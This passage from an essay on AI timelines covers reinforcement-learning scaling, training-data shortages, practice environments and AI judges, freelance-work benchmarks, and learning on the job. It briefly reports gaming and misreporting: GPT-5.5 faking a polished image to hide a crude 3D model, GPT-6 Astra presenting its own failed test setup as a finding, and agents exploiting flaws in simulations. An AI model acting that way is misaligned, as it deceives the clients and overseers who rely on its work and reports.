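The bits argument doesn't show how much better a model will get if a lab spends ten times as much. Ord tried to estimate this from OpenAI's published charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, a second essay from the autumn of 2025. Letting o1 think 100 times longer raised its score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more computing power for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more computing power.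 The chart for o3 fits this fairly well, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then estimated the cost of an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4:

1. Each new generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining.
2. Earlier research suggests that thinking about 1,000 times longer gives a similar gain.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer thinking does.

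Reinforcement learning therefore needs a million-fold increase in compute. Early increases added little to the total cost of training because reinforcement learning started as such a small share of it. If reinforcement learning grew from 1% of the cost of pretraining to 10%, the total rose by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, as they appeared to in xAI's July 2025 chart for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A million-fold increase from there would require replacing every GPU in xAI's data centre with five new data centres, and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". *How well does RL scale*, a version of the argument posted on a discussion forum, adds that this "lengthens timelines".

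Readers of the forum version raised two good objections. The first was that a constant inefficiency doesn't flatten the curve. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power as pretraining, the whole curve would shift, but each further tenfold increase in computing power would bring the same gain as before. Returns get worse only if the inefficiency grows during training, which it does as attempts get longer.

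The other objection was that thinking longer has a limit, and reinforcement learning raises it. Nobody expects Grok 4 without its reinforcement learning to match the finished model by thinking 100 times longer. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer thinking productive, and said most of its benefit came from this. But customers must then pay for the extra thinking every time they use the model, and someone who pays a dollar a day won't pay a thousand. He expected progress to slow, but said his main claim was only that growth in computing power would help less.

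In *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. It also thought Ord's 10,000-fold figure rested on too few data points from two early models. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a better training method gave more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's figure from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

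Those experiments are the most careful early study of the question. They took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and Khatri and colleagues fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after using computing power C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of the paper's longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, closely predicted the second half.

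They found that some changes to the method raise the ceiling, while others only help the model reach it sooner. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Starting from a better model also helped a great deal. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a larger model overtook the standard one with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. A ceiling measured with one model and one method is therefore weak evidence that AI in general is about to reach one.

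Companies reported longer runs in 2026. Microsoft AI describes gains that continued over thousands of updates and were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same improvement. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern, and smooth improvement on tasks the model had not seen in training. These results are consistent with Ord's view that improvement continues but each further gain takes more training, and they don't suggest that it is about to stop.

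In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such predictions are. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates, then trained for 150 more, nearly doubling the computing power used. A model trained only on mathematics kept improving along the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

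Their results also support Ord's worry about narrowness. Training on mathematics consistently improved performance in mathematics, but on many other tests it helped one of their two base models and harmed the other. However, these were fairly small models trained on one or two subjects, and leading labs train on many more subjects.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. In 12.7% of its answers, Cheng and colleagues' mathematics model used a strategy that the base model never used in 16 attempts at the same question. But if the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't use it in 16 attempts, so many of these strategies may not have been new.

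The effect is easier to see in chess, where a computer can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, where one wrong move meant a score of zero. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes taught the model to favor correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

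They also found that models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. For their smallest fully tested model, the best share of computing power to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If large language models behave similarly, Ord was too pessimistic in treating reinforcement learning separately from pretraining, because a model with better pretraining learns more from each attempt.

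### Slower progress or higher costs

So far, inefficient learning seems to have raised the cost of progress much more than it has slowed progress. A shortage of information should slow progress first on long tasks, where each bit takes the most tokens. But METR's time horizon was still growing about tenfold a year in November 2026, a year after Ord's essays. This doesn't refute Ord, because he had allowed for another jump or two, and progress might have been faster with a better way to learn. Labs also rarely publish how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how close the labs are to the expensive part of his curve.

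The large amount of computing power each attempt needs could still slow progress. Suppose the number of tokens in an attempt grows tenfold a year, in line with the time horizon, while computing power for training grows fourfold, as it was when Patel wrote in 2025. The number of attempts labs could run would then fall by 60% a year, to about a sixteenth after three years. Efficiency gains as fast as those Epoch AI describes would more than make up for this, but Epoch AI measured the cost of using models rather than of training them.

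Very long tasks also slow training in a way that more computing power can't fix, because each update should use attempts by a recent version of the model. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when training ran at most eight updates ahead of the attempts. At that limit, a thousand updates would take about four months if each attempt takes a day, and about ten years if each takes a month. Labs would have to manage with far fewer updates, or train agents on shorter tasks and rely on them to apply what they learn to longer ones. This delay seems a much better reason than the number of bits in a score to expect a long wait for agents that can run year-long projects.

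Labs could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how many attempts it takes to raise a model's success rate from 10% to 50% on tasks that take a person an hour, a day and a week. If the number stayed about the same, training costs would grow only as fast as the cost of each attempt, and cheaper computing could plausibly keep up. If week-long tasks needed many times more attempts, credit assignment would be getting harder as tasks get longer, and Ord's case for longer timelines would be much stronger. Labs should also test the same models in professions they weren't trained for, since a lab could pay for enough attempts in coding and still have to start again with accounting.

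## Whether there is training data for work that is hard to check

A lab that wants to train an agent in accounting could run short of human-written text for pretraining, or of realistic tasks that the agent can attempt repeatedly and that somebody can score. The shortage of text is the older worry, but the shortage of practice tasks is a much better reason to expect long timelines.

### The stock of human text

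In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Rough arithmetic gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that stock. If the largest training sets then doubled every year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little over four years, in 2028. *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives a similar range.

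Progress could continue after that, because developers can make better use of the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, measured how much this has helped so far. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. The 2019 pair was the design of GPT-2 and about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The 2025 pair was OLMo-2, an open model, and UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection.

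They trained small models on combinations of older and newer text and recipes, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Newer text cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains seem to overlap, since together they cut it by a factor of about 15, rather than the 44 we would get by multiplying them.

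The largest runs in this experiment used only 10^19 arithmetic operations, and the largest version of Llama 3 took nearly four million times as many. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for big models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a lab has to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower quality. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was making enormous training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure.

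An earlier estimate put efficiency gains at threefold a year, or about 700-fold over six years, so a 15-fold gain leaves most of the progress unaccounted for. Even so, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data might explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

If that is right, it slightly weakens the case for short timelines, because most of the newer collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving a fixed archive by filtering it. Meta's Ardalani, Kang and colleagues also considered the effect of filtering choices on larger models poorly understood, so they trained more than 2,000 models on 23 curated datasets to study it in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026).

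Synthetic text, which models generate, is the obvious way to get more training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, a newer Alibaba model trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't cover that material.

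Synthetic text is easiest to trust when a program can filter out the mistakes, such as code that fails its tests. There is no such filter for advice on how to run a department. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, and they consider it a crucial question whether such text can expand the supply of training data.

By November 2026 the shortage of text had not visibly stopped progress in pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their loss was still falling. Much of the progress in the previous two years had also come from reinforcement learning, which uses tasks rather than text. Someone who expects text to run out in 2028 therefore needs a further argument for a long timeline.

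### Giving a model somewhere to practise

Reinforcement learning needs an environment, a piece of software in which a model can practise a task. It has a starting situation, a set of actions the model can take, and a scorer. For the online shop's faulty loop, the model starts with the code, acts through a terminal, and is scored by the shop's tests. The software restores the original code after each attempt, so the model can make thousands of attempts from the same starting point.

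Environments have become a large expense. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

A sales call is much harder to turn into a training environment. Real customers are slow, and they can't take the same call twice without remembering the first. The lab could have another model play the customer, but the agent would then learn what persuades that model, which may not persuade people.

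The score is also very noisy, because most customers decide mostly for reasons unrelated to the call. Suppose a better pitch raises the share of calls that end in a sale from 10% to 12%. A company would have to make about 3,800 calls with each pitch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By contrast, a programmer can often find out whether a fix works by running the tests once.

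A year-long management project is even harder to check. Nobody can rerun the year with a different manager, so nobody knows how much the manager contributed to the result. A simulation would need believable colleagues, suppliers and competitors, and the agent could learn to exploit a flaw in any of them.

A lot of office work falls between these extremes, because it ends in something a person can inspect, such as a floor plan or an advertisement. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 such projects that professionals had done on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

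These figures give a crude estimate of the cost of training agents this way. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 projects in one profession at $633 each and has a model attempt each of them 100 times. The projects would cost about $6 million. If three people each spent ten minutes judging every attempt, at $50 an hour, the judging would cost $25 million. Repeating this for 500 professions would cost about $16 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in more than $100 billion a year by July 2026, so they could probably afford it. But ten minutes is very little time to check a building design, and if each judge spent an hour on each attempt, the total would rise to nearly $80 billion. Recruiting so many judges would also take a very long time.

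An accurate AI judge would solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the RLI with Scale Labs, built a judge that opened the files in real design software and inspected them as a client would. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the center adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people accepted only 6.25%. Even if the judge recognised every good project, people had rejected about two-thirds of the work it accepted, so a lab that trained a model with it would mostly be rewarding bad work.

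In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file. Agents are still poor at using 3D software, so the AI judge shared a weakness with the AI it was judging.

The judge did put the models in nearly the right order, which matters because reinforcement learning depends on which attempts are better than average, not on their absolute quality. But it is easier to tell a strong model from a weak one than to compare two attempts by the same model. Training would also reward attempts that the judge overrated, so the judge's rankings would probably get worse as training went on.

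### The argument that AI will stay narrow

AI could become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at management if labs can build good environments for one but not the other. Tadepalli calls this a "fuzzy-task bottleneck" between AI that can do all AI research and AI that beats experts at everything. The idea is consistent with Ege Erdil's doubts about a software-only intelligence explosion, since the stock of real-world data would hardly grow during such an explosion.

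Cindy Wu made a sharper version of the argument on X, replying to Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030. She objected that "climbing a metric involves defining it". In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague ideas of good performance into precise measures that a model can't cheat. Those measures need their own data and environments, and she thought Patel had skipped the problem by assuming that AI would automate the data too.

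Wu's objection becomes stronger as models' remaining faults get subtler, because a fault that an experienced user struggles to describe is also hard to write into a scoring rule. When Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2, he found that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors, which made them harder to describe.

Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as pretraining loss. Researchers could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. None of these measures depends on a particular design of AI.

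Patel also argues that learning methods are general even when the tasks used to develop them are narrow. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be very good at generating images. They debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and these models are now useful in many other fields. He accepts that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", but points out that it is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. He expects AI researchers to achieve a similar improvement in a single year.

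Patel doesn't think the data needs outside experts either. He says pretraining data has improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering and at making synthetic text, although his study covered only filtering. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that automated researchers could do much of this work by trial and error, training models on different data and comparing how well they perform.

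Patel's history is right, but it shows only that a method can move to a new field once that field has data. The Transformer could learn to make images because the internet already had billions of them. It does not follow that practice in one field makes a model good at another that has little data. To do well in fields with little data, models would need either to transfer skills from other fields or to learn from far fewer examples.

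His measures have a similar limit. A model that learns video games quickly will probably learn management quickly too, but it still needs some experience of management and someone to tell it how well it is doing. Wu's objection is therefore a stronger argument that other professions will take longer than that AI research will stall.

### Scores on freelance and professional work

The best evidence on this dispute is how much models have improved at work that is hard to score. On the RLI, they have improved very quickly:

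| When | Best model | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, autumn 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The autumn figure comes from Scale Labs and the November figure from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Hinchcliffe estimates that the figure doubles roughly every three months, but warns against extrapolating the trend. One more doubling would bring it to 83%, and a second is impossible because it would exceed 100%.

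Models are still much better at mathematics and code than at freelance work. In the autumn, Fable 5.1 completed 99.1% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long programming jobs, but only 17.9% of the freelance projects. According to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. It scored 20.8% on the RLI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A client would still turn down more than half of its freelance work.

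So AI is better at work that is easy to check, as the argument predicts, but it is also improving at work that is hard to check. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is very hard to reconcile with a firm barrier between the two.

Some of the rise probably came from larger budgets and added feedback. At launch, each project had a budget of up to $30. By July the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised the work so that the first could revise it. The change from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 is harder to attribute to these improvements because it was so large and so quick.

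Models may also have improved first at the parts of these projects that a program can check. Among the failures at launch, 36% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early, and 18% involved corrupt or unusable files. A developer could easily write tests for both. Poor quality, which takes judgement to recognise, was a problem in 46% of the failures. (Some projects failed in more than one way.) If models have mostly fixed the first two problems, further progress towards 100% will be slower.

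The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a professional and found that models did no worse on the long ones. The models still could not transcribe music in July, though a skilled person can do it quickly, and they took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon is therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do this kind of work, even if the trend continues.

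Tests of other professional work also give middling scores. On Scale Labs' tests of professional reasoning, the best models scored about 60 out of 100 in finance and 62 in law. On Epoch AI's own office tasks, the best models averaged 65% in October. Hong and colleagues found that these models did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

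But the range of tasks that models can do keeps growing. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks, taken from the US government's list of what each occupation involves. It found steady, fairly even improvement across these tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them. This counts against the idea that training on code and mathematics helps only with code and mathematics. However, the study included only tasks that a language model can do in text, so it is least informative about the work where the shortage of data should be worst.

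The RLI has the same weakness. It leaves out any project that involves dealing directly with clients or takes a long time to evaluate, so neither the sales call nor the year-long management project would qualify. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that even high scores on the RLI and two similar benchmarks would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. The benchmarks' tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas a large part of many jobs is working out what the task is.

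### Transfer or more training data

RLI scores may have risen because models are applying what they learned from checkable tasks to design and video, or because labs paid for a lot of practice in design and video. Outsiders can't tell which, because labs rarely say what they train on.

The difference matters a great deal for timelines because, if skills transfer, AI should keep improving even at work that nobody can score. If labs are instead buying practice in each field, progress depends on how fast they can build environments, and it should slow sharply when they reach jobs such as management. A commenter on the LessWrong post about running out of data asked what it would cost to train AI for every major job the way labs now train it for mathematics and coding, and how far AI could reduce that cost by doing some of the work. My rough estimate of $16 billion to $80 billion suggests that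 cost alone won't stop the labs where people can judge the finished product, but it doesn't cover work whose results take a year to appear.

Published experiments on transfer, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues, are small and inconclusive. A lab could run a far better experiment by taking two copies of a leading pretrained model, training one with reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, and giving the other no reinforcement learning. Freelance clients could then judge work from both copies without knowing which copy produced it. The lab should repeat this with models of several sizes, because the most important question is whether transfer increases with model size. If it does, the shortage of practice tasks will matter less with each generation of models.

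Companies could test the hardest cases directly. A large call centre could assign calls at random to experienced staff or to an AI agent that had never practised selling, and compare their sales. It would need only a few thousand calls in each group to detect a fairly small difference. Management would take much longer to test, since a company would have to give agents many separate projects and wait for the results.

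## Whether models can learn from few examples and on the job

People learn most jobs from a few examples and then by doing the work, without anyone building a practice environment for them. An agent that could do the same would need far less of the practice data that labs are short of. Today's models can pick up a new task quickly during a session, but they need enormous amounts of data to learn anything permanently.

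### How much more data a model needs

Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares this with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. At three-quarters of a word per token, 100 million words is about 130 million tokens, so Llama 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as much text as a child encounters. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the newest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference.

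The figure for children is an extrapolation from recordings of children under four, who heard a few million words a year from adults. It could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but that is small next to a factor of 100,000. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the model learns much more than the child. Llama 3 can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in several languages, and much of its training text went into teaching it such things.

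Patel makes a fairer comparison, between a person and a model that both already have a broad education. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. To teach a pretrained model one professional skill, labs hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. The model may then attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice.

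But pretrained models learn very efficiently from their current input. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, and GPT-6 Astra completed the new games in ARC-AGI-3 with about half as many actions as the median person. The inefficiency is mostly in how training changes the weights.

### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

One reply is that the comparison is unfair because a child doesn't start from nothing. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. People took under two minutes to finish the original and more than twenty to finish the altered version. Much of what looks like fast learning is therefore prior knowledge, as when a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours after 16 years of watching how objects move.

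Some of that prior knowledge could come from evolution, but the genome doesn't have room for much of it. The human genome's three billion or so letters can hold at most 750 megabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution instead found a very good way of learning, including what the brain should try to get right. That would still give people an advantage over machines, and nobody knows how long it will take to find an equivalent.

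Children also see, hear and touch things, and estimates of how much data this adds vary widely. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, a small fraction of Llama 3's training text. But if we count the raw signals from the eyes, at about 10 bits a second for each of a million nerve fibres, a 12-year-old has received some 50 times as much information as that text contains.

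Patel objects that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so this large amount of sensory data can't be what makes people clever. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar point, though it describes deaf and blind people as much worse at language tasks. It also considers whether children learn quickly because they choose what to explore. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but the things children choose don't look especially informative. The objection about blindness counts strongly against the idea that the amount of data matters, but less against the idea that acting in the world matters, since blind people do that too.

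The brain is also bigger than any model. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. Larger models do learn more from the same text, but a standard formula suggests a limit:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If a developer has split the computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so it could reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

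(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, which gives a factor of 8.5. Patel gets about 10 from older constants. Either way, size alone can't explain a gap of 100,000. However, the formula describes models trained on each text once with ordinary settings, and a better training method could make larger models much more efficient.

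### Training on as little text as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well models can learn from a limited amount of text. Researchers train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and counts how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability.

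Models trained on realistic, child-sized collections of text still generally fall short of people's grammar, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which compared some of the best entries in the BabyLM contest and related models. Most of the models had read their text three to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Imitating childhood more closely hasn't helped much. Showing models simple sentences first brought no consistent improvement, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the contest for models trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own baseline models.

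The most important result for timelines may be that models need a great deal of data before they can learn from a few examples in a prompt (in-context learning). Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that models don't reliably develop this ability from as little text as a child encounters. They cite earlier research in which the circuits it requires formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times that amount.

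These models are small, though. Researchers can train a competitive entry for the 10-million-word contest in minutes on a single GPU, and by some estimates the entries use less computation than a child's brain. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that scores rose strongly with computing power, but the relationship was less consistent the following year.

Labs have a growing reason to use more computing power on each piece of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. The simplest way to use more computing power on each text is to train on it repeatedly. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier research found that repeating text for up to four passes is almost as good as training on new text. After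 that the gains shrink quickly, and the model eventually memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim and colleagues postponed this with much stronger weight decay, a constant pressure on the weights to stay small, which makes memorising harder. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, made hundreds of passes, saved many versions of the model along the way, and trained each new version partly to match the one before. The savings were substantial:

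| Study | Text used | Reduction in data for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens of web text | 5.2-fold, estimated for unlimited computing power |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 billion tokens of mathematics, for a model that was already pretrained | 17.5-fold |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens of web text | 12.9-fold |

Combining many models takes more computation for every answer, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the benefit. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) instead changed the model's design. They passed each token through the same layer up to 32 times, which adds computation without adding many weights. Sixteen passes worked best, but the average score rose only from 45.1 to 46.2.

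It is unclear whether any of these methods will work for the largest models. Kim and colleagues expect their fivefold saving to persist with more text. Qin and colleagues found a limit to the benefit of repeating or paraphrasing text, and this limit falls as models and datasets grow. Their fitted formula implies that, with 20 tokens of text per weight, repetition could make the text worth at most about five times as much for a model with 600 million weights, and 2.5 times as much for one with 7 billion. They tested nothing above 600 million weights, so the figure for 7 billion is an extrapolation. Even with a 13-fold saving at full scale, Llama 3 would still need several thousand times as much language as a child.

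### What inefficient learning costs

A lab can afford to train a model very inefficiently because it only has to train it once. If teaching a skill costs $100 million and customers use it in a billion sessions, the training adds ten cents to the cost of each session. Patel makes this argument himself, and thinks AI can be enormously valuable in common, predictable tasks without learning as efficiently as a person.

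The argument is weaker for jobs where new problems keep coming up. Patel counts software engineering as one of these jobs, and in June he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was then. The argument also doesn't work for knowledge that only one company has, because the cost can't be spread over a billion sessions.

The gap in learning efficiency between humans and models is a good reason for wide uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, but a weaker reason for confidence that it will arrive late. Human brains learn far more efficiently than current models, so better methods are possible, and someone could find one that brings a sudden jump in ability. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the gains so far have mostly required more computing power.

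### Why a model starts each session afresh

Suppose an online shop hires a person and an AI agent to handle complaints. After six months, the person knows which courier loses parcels, which customers exaggerate, and when the manager will approve a refund. The agent has handled as many complaints, but its weights are the same as on its first day. Its developer trained them once and now uses identical copies for millions of customers. The agent kept what it worked out during a session in its working memory, which the system clears when the session ends.

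Patel's calculation about the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 compares these two kinds of storage:

1. At 16 bits each, the weights hold about 1.1 trillion bits. Divided among 15 trillion training tokens, this is about 0.07 bits per token.
2. While the model reads, each of its 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token, so that it can refer back to them later. At two bytes per number, this takes 320 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits.
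3. The working memory therefore uses about 35 million times as much space per token.

This helps explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window. The weights can't contain a full record of the training data, but the model can use the chapter's text directly.

But the ratio greatly exaggerates how much more the model learns from its current input. Anyone with the text and the weights could recompute the working memory exactly, so it contains no more information about the text than the text itself. Toby Ord estimates that the text contains about 3 bits per token, only some 40 times the 0.07 that the weights can hold. The 0.07 is also an average over an enormous amount of text. If Meta had trained the same model on a tenth as much text, the figure would be ten times higher even though the model would be worse.

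The calculation also doesn't show that weights lack the space to store experience from work. A busy agent might read and write 100,000 tokens a day, or about 300,000 bits of information. A small set of 100 million extra weights could in principle hold over 5,000 days of this. Even if training could use only a tenth of that space, the weights could hold about two working years. The hard part is getting the right information into the weights without damaging what the model has already learned.

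### Longer inputs and written notes

The simplest remedy is never to clear the working memory. The agent would have every past complaint available, and in-context learning already works well. But at 320 kilobytes per token, 100,000 tokens a day would fill about 7 terabytes in a working year, some 50 times the size of the model. The model would also have to compare each new token with more than 20 million earlier ones. Newer designs reduce both the storage and the number of comparisons. Karpathy mentioned one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which compares each new token with only part of the earlier text. He expects such methods to help, but thinks people also move some knowledge out of working memory.

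Deployed products mostly rely on written notes. ChatGPT can save facts about a user, and coding agents such as Claude Code read a file of instructions about the project when they start. The agent in the shop could end each day by writing down what it had learned about couriers and refunds. Keeping notes costs a company little, and people can read and correct them. The company can also give the same notes to a thousand agents at once, which it can't do with an employee's experience.

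A note helps only if the agent notices what matters and can put it into words. Patel illustrates this problem with the example of teaching the saxophone by passing written notes from one student to the next. Notes can also lose useful detail even when the task is simple to describe. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning as well as its own notes. That result is also encouraging, because a fairly simple memory feature solved the problem. But ARC-AGI-3's games are short compared with a job, and Khanal and colleagues found that a simple memory system helped none of the ten open models they tested on long tasks.

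### Moving experience into the weights

Karpathy proposed an equivalent of sleep, in which a model would make what it learned permanent by training a small set of extra weights on practice material drawn from its recent sessions. Patel asked him whether lasting learning might emerge if developers rewarded a model for doing well over many sessions, as in-context learning emerged from pretraining. Karpathy was doubtful, because a model always restarts from the same point with nothing in its working memory. But a model that can write notes or train itself carries something from one session to the next, so Patel's idea is worth testing.

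The best-known obstacle to updating weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A toy model with two weights, *a* = 4 and *b* = 6, shows why. It answers one question by computing *a* + *b*, which gives the correct answer, 10. It answers a second question with *a* alone, which gives 4, but the correct answer is 7. Training it on the second question raises *a* to 7 and leaves *b* unchanged, because that answer doesn't depend on *b*. The model now gets the second question right but answers 13 to the first.

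Mixing old examples into the training solves this, because the model then settles on *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, which answers both correctly. In a real model, almost every weight contributes to many abilities, so a developer needs a very broad set of old examples and has to pay to train on them again with every update. Extra weights for each user leave the original ones untouched, but they can still interfere with how the model behaves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, still lists catastrophic forgetting and the lack of human-like continual learning among the weaknesses of deployed models.

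A day's work also gives our agent too little to learn from. Even with the 17.5-fold saving, Kim and colleagues used 4 billion tokens of mathematics to improve an already pretrained model, 40,000 times as many as our agent sees in a day. Karpathy's proposal therefore includes practice material that the model writes for itself.

A model that trains on its own writing can suffer from model collapse, meaning its output becomes steadily less varied. Karpathy thinks this is one reason models can't yet learn as people do. Experiments with limited text have been more encouraging. Kim and colleagues got a better model by training a fresh copy of the same design on the first one's output, and Mandal and colleagues got better results by training each version to match its predecessor. However, both groups also kept using real text, and neither was trying to teach a model a job.

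Even a working method for learning on the job would be awkward to sell. Developers now test one model before release. If each customer's copy were updated every night, it could develop bad behavior after the tests, or a user could deliberately train it to misbehave.

### Whether notes are enough

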